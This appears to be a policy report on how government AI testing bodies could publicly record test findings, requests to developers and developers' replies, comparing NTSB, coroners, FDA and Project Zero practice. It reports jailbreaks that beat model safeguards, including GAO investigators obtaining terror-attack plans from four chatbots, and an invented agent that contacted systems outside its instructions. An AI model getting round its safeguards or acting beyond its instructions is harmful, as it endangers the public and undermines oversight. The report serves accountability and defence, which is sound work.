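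It would be hard to see if a developer cooperated less without withdrawing from testing altogether. It might hand over its model a week later than before, refuse to switch off a safeguard, or become less frank on calls. Neither government publishes the dates on which it gets access. Bad publicity can't easily explain the access problems that worried a House of Commons committee in May 2024, because UK AISI had not yet named any company in its results.

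The testing bodies may also have published only what they expected companies to tolerate. CAISI has published nothing about American models since 2024, so the record is short. Announcing a refusal is the disclosure most likely to drive companies away, and no testing body has done it, so there is no evidence of its effect.

### The reasons applied to the five items

The table shows how far each reason supports withholding each item.

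| Reason | Model and version | Methods | Findings | Changes made | Requests declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help for attackers | No support | Strong for exact tasks; weak for subjects and dates | Strong for working attacks and some biology; weak for most scores | Strong for how a filter works; weak for the fact of a change | Strong for details of an open flaw; weaker for its existence |
| Training for the test | No support | Strong for questions still in use | Strong for transcripts that repeat the questions | No support | No support, if the notice omits the questions |
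| Trade secrets and markets | Until the developer announces the model | Weak, since the methods are the government's | Strong for design details; short delay for the rest | Strong for engineering details | Strong for technical reasons; weak for the refusal itself |
| "Tested" read as "approved" | Calls for a note on what the test covered | Calls for more detail | Calls for more detail | Calls for a note on what remains unfixed | Favours disclosure |
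| Developers leaving | Weak, on present evidence | Weak | Plausible, but past reports caused no visible exit | Weak, since repairs reflect well on the developer | Strongest here, and untested |

### What the public would gain

Publication would let people check whether testing leads developers to change their models. The governments pay for tests, but companies decide what to do about the results. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked in the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* what role government testing plays when companies are also encouraged to run their own evaluations or hire evaluators. Dated findings and changes would help answer his question, but a list of models and scores would not, because a company can sell a model unchanged after it does badly in a test.

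Secrecy also leaves officials unable to show that they treat companies alike. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported allegations surrounding Protect Democracy's lawsuit that secrecy could be hiding corruption. Londoño expects people to suspect cronyism when officials let a model through, and to ask the same questions when officials block one, as happened with Fable. These suspicions are unproven. To test them, an outsider would have to compare how officials treated similar weaknesses in two companies' models, including what they asked for, how long they gave each company and what they did if it refused.

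The choice of trusted partners raises the same problem. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal notes that there are no established criteria for the title, so nobody can check whether a company deserves it. It recommends that NIST publish some. Large companies have already influenced the framework in ways that others could not see at the time. Politico reported, according to Campus Technology, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google asked to continue A/B testing (comparing different versions of a product) during development without government interference. The White House agreed. The request may have been reasonable, but smaller competitors had no public draft to comment on.

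Smaller developers also fear a commercial disadvantage. Nolan reports that some companies working on open models expect customers to prefer closed alternatives that seem "government-approved", and don't know whether they could submit their own. Being excluded from testing may also help some of them catch up, because it removes a possible obstacle to release. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition from left and right that wants the framework published. The eligibility rules would be more useful to smaller developers than any test result.

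Buyers need the findings. Campus Technology points out that customers will not know which tests officials performed, what counted as a pass or how one model compares with another. Londoño adds that the findings could help a company judge whether a later failure came from the model or from how the company used it. Senator Ted Budd, in a letter published by his office, cited CAISI's work on DeepSeek as information that helps businesses avoid unsafe products. The same argument applies to American products, although Budd did not say so.

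Budd also argued that open findings benefit later researchers, who can catch mistakes such as the conflicting scores for o1. But scientists often need more than scores. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the evaluation of AI agents, told the Associated Press that a tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a huge mistake along the way. To find it, scientists would have to read transcripts of the agent's steps, which are among the records that testers have most reason to protect. Testing bodies could give vetted researchers access to the transcripts now and publish them once the tests are retired.

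Finally, publicity gives a developer a reason to fix what testers find. OpenAI proposed that CAISI should recommend fixes but have no power to block a release, and that developers should publish the findings and how they responded. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), by the company's head of global affairs, also backed public disclosure of developers' risk assessments and their results. However, OpenAI was proposing mandatory evaluations for the most capable models. A company that would accept the risk of embarrassment under a rule that also bound its competitors might still refuse to publish findings voluntarily if they did not.

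Khan thinks such disclosure would work for most of OpenAI's proposal but not for catastrophic risks. A published warning does not stop a launch, and a later lawsuit can't undo a disaster. Anthropic also says transparency alone is not enough against the most serious dangers. Publicity is a weak substitute for the power to block a model, but it may be the strongest pressure CAISI and UK AISI can apply.

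### A serious flaw two weeks before launch

Suppose a developer plans to launch a closed model on March 15. On March 1, government testers find a jailbreak that makes the model write working attack code in eight of ten attempts. They report it to the developer the next day. They ask the developer to block the technique and let them retest before launch. The developer adds a filter, and on March 13 the jailbreak works in one of ten attempts.

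A notice in early March would not put the model's users at risk, because outsiders can't use the model yet. It might endanger the developer's existing products if they share the weakness. The commercial reasons for waiting are also strongest at this stage.

Security researchers deal with a similar problem in ordinary software. They usually tell the company first and publish after a deadline. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. Since 2025 it has also announced within about a week that it has reported a flaw, naming the company and product but giving no technical details. The government could adapt that practice as follows:

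| Time | What to publish or share | Reason for the timing |
|---|---|---|
| At once, March 2 | One more serious weakness in a running total, without the developer's name | Attackers and competitors learn almost nothing |
| After the fix, on launch day, March 15 | The version, test dates, type of weakness, change made and both success rates | People can now use the model |
| After a fixed delay, May 31 (90 days from the report) | A general account of the technique, the wording of the request and the developer's reply | The developer has had time to protect its other products |
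| Never public while still dangerous; cleared overseers only | The exact prompts, the attack code and questions still in use | Attackers could use them, or developers could train for them |

The notice should include the number of attempts, because ten is a small sample. A jailbreak with a true success rate of 40% has about a 5% chance of succeeding no more than once in ten attempts. Readers should also learn whether the testers tried to get around the new filter or only repeated the old attack.

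The 90 days must run whether or not the developer fixes the flaw. Otherwise a developer could keep a flaw secret by never fixing it. If the developer launches the model without a fix, the launch-day notice could say that testers reported a serious flaw in the protections against cyber misuse and that it remains. That would encourage some attackers, but they already have reason to try, since UK AISI's red team has broken a leading chatbot's safeguards within hours. The notice would also let customers postpone using the model or add their own protections.

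A notice like this also depends on an agreed meaning of "serious", because without one, officials could badly damage a company over a trivial flaw. During the Fable dispute, officials were looking for a common way to rate jailbreaks and decide when the government should intervene, according to a Politico report relayed by Awesome Capital's *WH, Anthropic said to draft AI security standards* (2026).

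Open-weight models need a different disclosure timetable because no fix can reach every copy people have downloaded. A warning helps most before the developer releases the weights, and the details of an attack may have to stay secret for much longer than 90 days.

### Naming a developer that refused

If the developer in the example had declined to add the filter, the government could put the most pressure on it by publishing its name and the refusal. But doing so would also give other developers their strongest reason to avoid testing.

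Some invented figures show how the two effects interact. Suppose the repair would delay the launch at a cost of $5 million. If refusals stay secret, refusing costs nothing, and a developer that cares only about money will refuse. If refusals are made public and the bad publicity would cost it $20 million in lost business, it will make the repair. But before submitting its next model, it will consider the chance of another such request. If that chance is one in four, testing costs it $1.25 million on average (0.25 × $5 million), and it will take part only if it expects to gain more than that from the testers' advice, customers' trust or good relations with the government.

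Harsher publicity for refusing to make a repair would not change that $1.25 million, because the developer makes the repair and so avoids the publicity. But the government could make it more expensive to refuse testing altogether by naming the companies that do, as the House of Commons committee recommended. A developer that would lose $3 million in business by being named would do better to take part.

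The calculation assumes that the testers asked for the right repair, which won't always be true. The filter that Anthropic added to Fable also blocked harmless programming requests, and a developer might reasonably reject a repair that does more harm than good. Officials should therefore publish the developer's reply next to the request, and update the notice if the developer later makes the repair, as Anthropic did with Fable.

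Leaving out the developer's name is a poor compromise when there are so few companies. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers, so if a government announced that one of them had refused to fix a problem, the others would come under suspicion too.

The testers might also change their behaviour. Those who want to stay on good terms with a company could make suggestions by phone, or describe a request as a finding so that the company has nothing to decline. A policy of disclosing refusals would work only if testers also had to put their requests in writing.

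On the present evidence, naming a developer seems justified when it is selling a model with a serious weakness it hasn't fixed, and has had both its 90 days and a chance to reply. Its customers then face a risk that the developer knows about and they don't. Refusals over minor flaws, or over models that were never released, could be reported only in the totals. How developers would react is unknown. A government could find out with less risk by announcing the policy in advance and applying it only to models submitted afterwards. It would then not name any company that had agreed to testing on other terms.

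## How do other public safety bodies report tests and the responses to them?

CAISI and UK AISI have disclosed least about the changes developers made after a test and the requests developers declined. Other public bodies routinely publish both, including some with no more power to force a change than CAISI and UK AISI.

### Grades for every reply

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent American agency that investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and major accidents in other kinds of transport. It can't order anyone to change a product or a rule. It sends each recommendation to whoever is best placed to act, such as a manufacturer, a regulator or a trade union. Then it publishes the recommendation in a searchable database and grades the reply. The main grades, as defined in NTSB's *Status Explanation*, are:

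| Grade | When the board uses it |
|---|---|
| Open, await response | The board has just issued the recommendation |
| Open, acceptable response | The recipient plans to do what the board asked |
| Open, unacceptable response | The recipient disagrees or is too slow, and the board wants it to reconsider |
| Closed, acceptable action | The recipient did what the board asked |
| Closed, acceptable alternate action | The recipient met the same objective in another way |
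| Closed, unacceptable action | The recipient still disagrees and further argument would be useless, or it took too long |
| Closed, unacceptable action, no response received | The recipient never replied |
| Closed, reconsidered | The recipient rejected the recommendation and persuaded the board that it was right |
| Closed, no longer applicable | Events made the recommendation irrelevant |

Several of these grades would suit AI testing. A developer that repaired a weakness in its own way would get credit for an alternate action. If it showed that the requested filter would block too much harmless work, the testers could mark their request as reconsidered. A grade can also change over time. In the dispute over Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's reported refusal could have counted as an open, unacceptable response in mid-June and as acceptable action once the new filter worked. Staff assess each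 reply, but the board's members must approve the grade, so the people who deal with a company every week don't make the final decision.

The public record of a closed National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) case can show what the board asked for, what the company changed, and whether the board was satisfied. In September 2022 a DHC-3 Otter seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay in Washington state, killing all ten people aboard. Investigators found that a small lock ring was missing from the mechanism that controls the angle of the horizontal tail. NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* sets out how the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, responded to each of three recommendations. The company told mechanics to replace the ring every time they take the mechanism apart, warned operators about unapproved seals, and rewrote the assembly instructions. The board closed all three recommendations in April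 2026.

In 2025 the board issued 131 recommendations. It recorded 67 acceptable closures and nine unacceptable ones, so 88% of closures were acceptable. Dividing either closure count by 131 would be wrong because recommendations usually stay open for several years. The board also counts each new recommendation once but counts its closure separately for each recipient.

The 88% is also flattering because it leaves out every open recommendation. PHMSA, the federal agency for pipelines and hazardous materials, still lists a January 2008 recommendation on lithium batteries as open. That recommendation is graded "acceptable response", which means only that the agency has a suitable plan.

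Journalists have used the database to reach less favourable totals. In InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air*, reporters counted 1,396 recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration since 2000 and found that nearly a quarter had ended as unacceptable or been replaced by a new recommendation after another crash. Not every replaced recommendation was refused, so the share of refusals must be lower. The railway regulator had acted on five of 81 recommendations, according to a journalism centre's analysis described in *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026). Nobody could make such counts for AI testing, even roughly, because neither government publishes the individual requests.

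### Tesla's silence

In 2016 a driver died in Williston, Florida, while using Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, on a road it was not designed for. In 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) asked Tesla and five other carmakers to limit where such systems could operate and to monitor drivers' attention better. The other five described what they would do, but Tesla did not officially respond, according to IMPO's *NTSB Chair Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*.

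The board then used publicity, the only pressure it had. In February 2020 its chairman announced that Tesla alone had failed to reply, according to KQED's *Apple engineer killed in Tesla crash was playing smartphone game, NTSB says*. His successor, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Elon Musk in October 2021, complaining that the company still hadn't answered. PBS's *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate* quotes her letter, which criticised Tesla for letting customers try new software on public roads before addressing the earlier design problems.

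BloombergQuint's *Tesla criticized for not responding to accident investigators* reports that Tesla nevertheless adjusted the steering-wheel sensors that check whether a driver is holding on, and in 2021 began using cameras inside the car to watch for inattention. The board had said in 2017 that such cameras could be useful. A company can therefore leave a request unanswered and still carry out part of it, perhaps for its own reasons. Readers would need a record of both replies and changes to see that Tesla had added the cameras but had not replied to the board.

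Federal agencies have less freedom to leave the NTSB's recommendations unanswered. PHMSA acknowledges that the law requires it to respond. The NTSB must also report to Congress every year on its recommendations and the responses, including any recommendations that the Transportation Department or the Coast Guard left in an unacceptable state, according to PolicyRisk's paraphrase of the statute. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* has an appendix for these. Congress therefore receives a list of refusals by government bodies without asking for it. None of the bills on AI testing would give it a similar list for developers.

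Publicity doesn't always get governments to act, either. In July 2026, six months after finishing its investigation of the mid-air collision near Reagan National Airport that killed 67 people, the NTSB complained that many of the safety gaps remained. It acknowledged that Congress had taken significant steps on many of its 50 recommendations.

CAISI and UK AISI could adopt the grades now, since they don't need a law to publish an opinion of a reply. The board's access to evidence is harder to copy, because an AI developer that dislikes its grade can withdraw from voluntary testing, while a carmaker can't withdraw from a crash investigation. The board can also issue subpoenas, although they don't always work. In a footnote to its 2026 report on a fatal crash involving Ford's BlueCruise system, NTSB recorded that Google had provided no data after several subpoena requests for phone records.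 CAISI and UK AISI could report just as plainly when a developer refuses them a model.

The NTSB's process is also much slower than AI development. Its Otter recommendations date from 2023 and took until 2026 to close, by which time an AI developer might have replaced its model several times. According to its covering letter, the board in 2026 closed a 2017 request for better data on automated vehicles as "unacceptable" and superseded, and asked the Transportation Department to answer new recommendations within 90 days. An AI testing body that worked at this speed would mark most of its requests "no longer applicable", and would need to review each open request whenever the developer released a new version.

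Finally, the details of a missing lock ring are of little use to a criminal, so the board can publish them. An AI testing body could publish the grade and the general subject of a request but would sometimes have to withhold the wording. The CSB, the American board that investigates chemical accidents, works with more hazardous material and still publishes similar grades, including one for cases where the reply was unacceptable or never came.

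### A legal duty to answer in England and Wales

Coroners in England and Wales investigate violent, unnatural and unexplained deaths. If a coroner finds a continuing risk to other people and thinks somebody should act, the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 requires the coroner to report to a person or organisation with the power to act. The recipient has 56 days to reply, unless the coroner allows more time. The reply must describe what the recipient has done or will do, with a timetable, or explain why it proposes to do nothing. The Chief Coroner can publish the report and the reply, and usually does.

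In October 2022 a London coroner sent one of these reports to Meta, Pinterest, Snap, Twitter and the British government. It followed the inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen a great deal of harmful material on social media. The coroner was concerned that the platforms did not separate children from adults, check users' ages, or stop their algorithms from recommending such material to children. He could not order the companies to change their products, but each had to answer the same public list of concerns, and any that planned no action had to explain why.

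Many replies to coroners' reports never become public. *Preventable Deaths Involving Medicines* (France, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) examined 704 reports published between 2013 and 2022. The researchers expected 1,245 replies and could not find 630 of them (51%) on the judiciary's website. Some of these may have been sent but not posted, so the share never sent was probably lower, but the researchers could not tell which were which. Since 2025 the Chief Coroner has published lists of recipients that failed to respond, which makes it easier to tell.

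The law sets no penalty for ignoring a coroner, and coroners don't grade the replies they get. A company that answers on time with a vague promise has the same public record as one that redesigned its product. The NTSB, by contrast, grades replies carefully but cannot make a private company send one.

The useful part for UK AISI is that recipients must either describe an action or explain why they will take none. The institute could ask for this in its agreements with developers, though only Parliament could make it a legal duty. A 56-day deadline would be far too long for a test that ends two weeks before launch. Reporting a concern and leaving the remedy to the recipient would suit AI better, because the developer knows its own system. But refusals would be harder to count, because the testers would not have asked for a specific change.

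### What the medicines regulator publishes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a company's confidential trial data before deciding whether the company may sell a new drug. If the agency approves a drug with a new active ingredient, it must publish a summary of its review within 48 hours and most of the file within 30 days. By law, the summary must cover "disagreements with the applicant" and within the review team, and how they were resolved. The FDA blacks out trade secrets, but doctors can still read the concerns its statisticians raised.

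For a long time the FDA published much less about the drugs it turned down than about those it approved. When it turns down a drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter", which lists the problems and often how the company could fix them. The agency generally kept these letters secret, so investors and patients relied on the company's press release.

Those press releases left out most of what was in the letters. Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA, who could read the secret letters, compared 61 of them with the companies' announcements in a 2015 article in *The BMJ*. Only 93 of the 687 statements in the letters, or 14%, matched statements in a press release. In 11 cases the company issued no press release at all. Seven letters reported more deaths among patients who took the drug, and only one of the seven companies mentioned this. The study is the best available measurement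 of what happens when a government leaves a company to describe official criticism of its product, which is how the public now learns about most AI testing. AI developers' system cards may well be more candid, though, because the drug companies were mostly writing for investors after the FDA had refused to approve a drug.

In July 2025 the FDA released more than 200 of these letters, all about products it had later approved. It added 89 in September, including some about products it had not approved, and promised to publish new letters soon after sending them. One of the September letters concerned MDMA as a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. When the FDA rejected the drug in August 2024, its developer, Lykos Therapeutics, announced that the agency wanted another large trial. The letter, published a year later, contained the agency's own objections, including its doubts about how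 long the benefit lasted.

AI testers could copy the FDA's timing by keeping the file confidential during the review and publishing most of it soon after launch. They could also copy the required account of disagreements, which would cover declined requests without a separate list of the developers that declined. Drug companies accept this because they cannot sell a new medicine without approval, whereas an AI developer needs no approval from CAISI or UK AISI. The FDA also normally spends ten months or more on a new drug, which leaves time to write careful reviews, while AI testers often have a few weeks. The FDA redacts mainly to protect companies, since a trial's results rarely help anyone cause harm, but an AI report would also need redactions for security.

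### Deadlines in software security

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency coordinates many reports of software flaws. If a vendor doesn't respond or won't agree to a reasonable timetable, the agency says it may publish the flaw as early as 45 days after first trying to contact the vendor.

Google's Project Zero gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If a vendor fixes it in that time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the update. A vendor that needs slightly longer can get up to 14 extra days. Otherwise, Project Zero publishes when the 90 days are up. The deadline is seven days for flaws that attackers are already using.

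In January 2015 Project Zero held to its deadline and published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix. Microsoft had asked it to wait and complained publicly that customers would suffer. The following month Google introduced the 14-day extension. The fixed deadline had briefly exposed users for no obvious benefit, and the extension solved that problem without letting vendors delay indefinitely.

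Of 376 flaws that Project Zero reported under its standard deadline between 2019 and 2021, vendors had fixed 351, or 93%, by early 2022. They had decided not to fix 14, and the other 11 remained unfixed. The deadline may not have caused the repairs, since vendors have other reasons to fix their software. But the figures show that a testing body can publish the number of declined requests without endangering anyone.

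Project Zero needs no legal power or agreement with the vendor, because it mostly tests software that anyone can obtain. AI testers could do the same after a model's release, but before release they need the developer's help. They could move faster than Project Zero, because the leading developers are few and the testers already talk to them. The developer of a closed model can also update it for all users at once, so there is less reason to wait 30 days after a repair before publishing.

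However, repairs to AI safeguards are harder to confirm than repairs to software. A programmer can often remove a software flaw completely, and a tester can check that the old attack no longer works. But a filter that blocks one jailbreak may still let through a reworded version of it.

### Covert tests of four AI platforms

On November 18, 2026, GAO, Congress's auditor, released the results of its own tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked GAO to examine how people could misuse commercial AI. In spring 2026, GAO investigators posed as ordinary users without telling the companies and tried to plan two kinds of terrorist attack. They got past the safeguards of all four platforms and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours.

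GAO chose the platforms from survey and web traffic data and assigned two at random to each scenario, according to MeriTalk (2026). It named all four in its report but labelled them only by letter in the detailed findings. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) explained that GAO also withheld the prompts and the techniques that beat the safeguards, because others might repeat the experiment. In Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, Kevin Walsh, a GAO director, described a "rigorous internal debate" over whether to publish at all. He thought keeping quiet would have meant ignoring the danger.

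This form of anonymity worked better than the colour names UK AISI used in 2024. Since all four platforms failed, users of each know that its safeguards failed, even though they can't tell which plan it produced. If only three had failed, readers seeing the same labels would have suspected the successful company too, and the other three would have been partly shielded from blame.

The versions are less clear. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists them as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. "The GPT-5 series" covers several models, so a business could not be sure that GAO had tested the one it used. By the time GAO published, at least five months after the tests, Google and OpenAI could point out that they had newer models. GAO dated its report October 16, so a month of the delay came after it had finished the report.

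GAO printed the companies' letters in its 61-page report, something CAISI and UK AISI don't do. Anthropic argued that GAO had not measured how much the AI helped compared with an ordinary internet search, and objected to any comparison between platforms tested on different scenarios. GAO agreed that it had run too few tests for statistical significance and that they did not support such comparisons. OpenAI wanted GAO to distinguish more clearly between what ChatGPT had supplied and what the investigators had added. GAO pointed OpenAI to its methods section and maintained that ChatGPT had provided information someone could use in an attack. Readers can judge these arguments for themselves, and the companies' objections help them interpret GAO's findings without negating them.

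All four companies said their products had improved since the tests, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). OpenAI gave the most specific evidence. It reran the requests behind 325 responses on GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or gave safer answers. It acknowledged that three of the original responses had fallen short of its policies, and said the new model refused the prompts behind them. This comparison of old and new versions is useful, but OpenAI ran it and GAO did not verify it. The comparison also reused the old prompts, whereas a determined attacker would change them after a refusal, as the investigators had done.

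AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) reported that Anthropic told GAO it could not verify the findings. In its October letter, the company asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. GAO was sensible to withhold the prompts from the public, but if it also withheld details that Anthropic needed to fix the weakness, it made the weakness harder to fix. CAISI and UK AISI handle disclosure to developers better, since they report weaknesses to them privately and sometimes test the fix.

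GAO didn't need the companies' agreement to run these tests because the products were already on sale. No company could refuse to take part or threaten to leave, which made it easier for GAO to name the companies. But an ordinary user's account doesn't give access to unreleased models or versions with the safeguards switched off, so covert testing can check what CAISI and UK AISI report but can't replace their work.

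The report contains no recommendations, so the companies had none to accept or decline. GAO directs recommendations to government agencies, and it was reviewing private products. When GAO audits agencies, it publishes their responses to its recommendations. In a review of federal AI use, GAO reported that ten of 19 agencies agreed with its recommendations, three partly agreed, four took no position and one disagreed, while the White House budget office accepted one recommendation and rejected another. GAO also updates these records. For a recommendation on weapons testing, it recorded that the Defense Department had agreed, what the department planned to do as of March 2026, and that the recommendation was still open.

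GAO has reported publicly even on covert security tests and the responses to them. The Transportation Security Administration secretly tests its own airport checkpoints and set up a process in 2015 to fix the weaknesses it finds. GAO reviewed that process and published an unclassified version of its report, which Defense Daily covered in *GAO Finds Mixed Results In TSA's Covert Testing Efforts*. Anyone, including a potential attacker, could read that the process had "not yet resolved any identified security vulnerabilities".

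## What would an adequate public record contain?

Several organisations have published detailed advice on how to describe the model, method and results when reporting an AI test. That covers about half of what the public would need. There is almost nothing in the advice on how to report what the testers asked a developer to change or how the developer responded. Anyone designing a record has to work out those parts from past disputes and the practice of other safety bodies.

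### What the published proposals cover

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out the most detailed reporting standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which covers tests of chemical and biological abilities. They wrote it mainly for developers' reports, but outside testers can use it too. A report should state the exact version tested, whether it matches the released one, and which safeguards were on. It should also give the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty for every score. A developer that tested only an earlier version gets full credit only if it also estimates how far the released version's abilities differ. *STREAM* grades the reporting, not the test, so a clear account of a poor test could still score well. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) uses the standard to compare developers' recent reports, and outsiders could check a government's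 record in the same way.

Their checklist also includes notable disagreements over what the results mean. Disclosing these would reveal cases where a developer refuses to fix a flaw because it thinks the flaw is harmless, but not cases where it accepts the finding and considers the repair too expensive.

Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, gives similar advice. Its *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks testers to state their purpose, methods, settings, uncertainty and conflicts of interest. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. ISED recommends different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies and developers. The industry's own scheme for biology tests, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, also has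 three levels. It allows main findings and limitations to be published but keeps specific weaknesses private.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and similar bodies that includes the United States and the United Kingdom, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026. The guide tells testers to define what they are measuring beforehand and to document each adjustment to their method. It doesn't cover interpreting results or trying to break safeguards, the work most likely to lead to a request for a change. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on draft guidance from CAISI, lists transparency as one of its aims. CAISI was advising others on open reporting more than a year after its own last report on an American model.

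In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026), a consultant on AI governance, focuses on what officials owe the public. She wants yearly figures on the models reviewed, the length of each review and the outcomes. She also wants unclassified summaries for Congress and a prompt public notice explaining any restriction that results from a review. Every review would end in one of five ways: release, release with conditions, limited release, a delay of fixed length, or a restriction under a named legal power. Of these proposals, hers comes closest to recording the changes developers made.

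The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, assign them to developers, and pay them from fees charged to companies that choose to join. This might make the auditors' findings more trustworthy, but the paper's four main recommendations do not include a duty to publish them.

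In the table, a dash means that the main recommendations do not cover the item.

| Proposal | Model and version | Methods | Findings | Changes made | Requests declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCaslin and colleagues | Exact version, and whether it matches the released one | Tasks, grading, safeguards | Scores with uncertainty; disagreements over meaning | – | – |
| ISED | Version and settings | Purpose, measures, datasets | Scores with uncertainty; limits | – | – |
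| De Mooy | Yearly number of models | Kinds of ability that trigger a review | Outcome of the review | Restrictions and conditions on release | – |
| Federation of American Scientists (clearinghouse) | – | Minimum standards for auditors | – | – | – |

### Ten fields for each test

A record covering all five items would need about ten fields. The last column shows which fields come from published proposals and which are inferences.

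| Field | What the testers enter | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Identifiers of the tested and released versions, with known differences | McCaslin and colleagues |
| Access | Dates of testing, of the report to the developer, and of release | Partly McCaslin and colleagues, who ask how long testers had to interpret results before release |
| Safeguards | Which were on or off in each test | McCaslin and colleagues |
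| Tests run and not run | Subjects and number of tasks; subjects left out, and why | ISED for tests run; UK AISI's 2024 list of untested skills for the rest |
| Findings | Results, number of attempts, uncertainty | McCaslin and colleagues; ISED |
| Requests | Exact wording, date, the office that asked, and the finding behind it | Inferred from the dispute over Claude Fable 5 |
| Reply | The developer's answer in its own words, with the date | Inferred from coroners' reports and the letters GAO prints |
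| Changes | What the developer changed and when, and any evidence that it had already planned to | Inferred from the doubts about cause in OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts |
| Retest | Results for the same attack and for new variants, or "not retested" | Inferred from UK AISI's repeated tests of OpenAI's safeguards |
| Withheld | Each kind of information left out, the reason, and a date for reconsidering it | ISED for the reasons; the date is inferred |

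The field for requests needs a firm definition, or officials will disagree about what belongs in it. A workable definition would be any suggestion from a government office, including one made by phone, that a developer change a tested model, its safeguards or its release plan, if the official expects an answer. The official would write the request down within two working days and send it to the developer, which could correct the wording. The definition must apply to every office, because the request to limit GPT-5.6 came from the White House and CAISI's files may not contain it.

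The entry should also name the standard the model failed to meet. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a commentary by a former White House staffer, complained in June 2026 that even the administration did not seem to know what a company had to do to get its approval. If nobody has set a standard, readers can't judge whether a refusal was reasonable.

For each request, the testers would choose a status adapted from the NTSB's grades: met, met in another way, partly met, declined, withdrawn, overtaken by a new version, or no reply. If the developer disagreed with the status, the record would include its objection.

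The entry for withheld information should state what was withheld, why, and when the decision will be reconsidered. For example, it could read "Prompts for one jailbreak, withheld because they may work on other products, to be reconsidered on August 2." Readers would then know what is missing and when to ask again, which they could not learn from "Some details omitted for security."

### A record for an invented model

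Suppose a developer called Aldermoor gives UK AISI early access to a model called Plover 2. Both names are invented. The institute reports its findings on February 1, 2027, and Aldermoor releases the model on February 16. The tables show the record in early May, once 90 days have passed since the report. On launch day, the public version would have included only the fact that a serious weakness remained in the protections against cyber misuse, and not the refusal.

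| Field | Public version | Added for cleared overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Tested: plover-2-0104. Released: plover-2-0212, with the changes below | Identifier of the helpful-only version; UK AISI's code name for the test |
| Access | January 4 to 29, starting three weeks later than agreed | Reason for the delay: a failed training run |
| Safeguards | On for the three findings below; off for tests of biological ability | Settings of each filter |
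| Tests run | Cyber, biology, safeguards, behaviour of agents | Tasks, transcripts and marking guides |
| Tests not run | Chemistry (no time); image tools (no access) | Nothing |
| Withheld | Jailbreak prompts, test questions, filter settings and one biology result (security); the reason for the delay and Aldermoor's trial data (commercial). To be reconsidered on August 2 | The withheld material itself |

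The ranges in the next table are 95% confidence intervals, calculated with the Wilson formula, which works reasonably well for small samples.

| | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | A jailbreak beat the biology filter in 31 of 40 attempts (62–88%) | An agent contacted systems outside its instructions in 9 of 60 runs (8–26%) | With the filters on, the model wrote working attacks for 7 of 25 known software flaws (14–48%) |
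| Request | Block the technique | Make the agent ask the user before contacting a new system | Add a filter that refuses to write such attacks |
| Aldermoor's reply | Agreed | Agreed for the app; business customers need agents that run unattended | Declined: the filter blocked 6% of ordinary security work in trials, and older models can write the same code |
| Change | New filter, February 9 | Confirmation step in the app, February 11 | None |
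| Retest | Same attack: 1 of 40 (0–13%). New variants: 5 of 40 (5–26%) | App: 0 of 60 (0–6%). Business version: not retested | None, since nothing changed |
| UK AISI's comment | Much better, but variants still get through | The risk remains for business customers | An older model wrote 5 of the 7 attacks; the request stands |
| Status | Met | Partly met | Declined |
| Added for cleared overseers | Prompts and the filter's design | Logs of each run | Aldermoor's trial data; the list of flaws |

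The new variants are an important part of the first request. If UK AISI had repeated only the original attack, customers would have read that its success rate had fallen from 78% to about 3%. The variants worked about 13% of the time, which is still a large improvement but means that some attacks still succeed.

The second request shows why the record needs a "partly met" status. A bank that runs Plover 2 unattended uses the version that Aldermoor did not change. If the record said only that Aldermoor had added a confirmation step, the bank might think its own agents had become safer.

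Aldermoor has a reasonable case for declining the third request. UK AISI confirmed most of what the company said about older models, although the 6% figure comes from Aldermoor's own trials. A security firm might agree with Aldermoor, while a hospital that never needs attack code might prefer a filtered model. Cleared overseers could check the trial data to see whether 6% was a fair estimate.

### Totals for every six months

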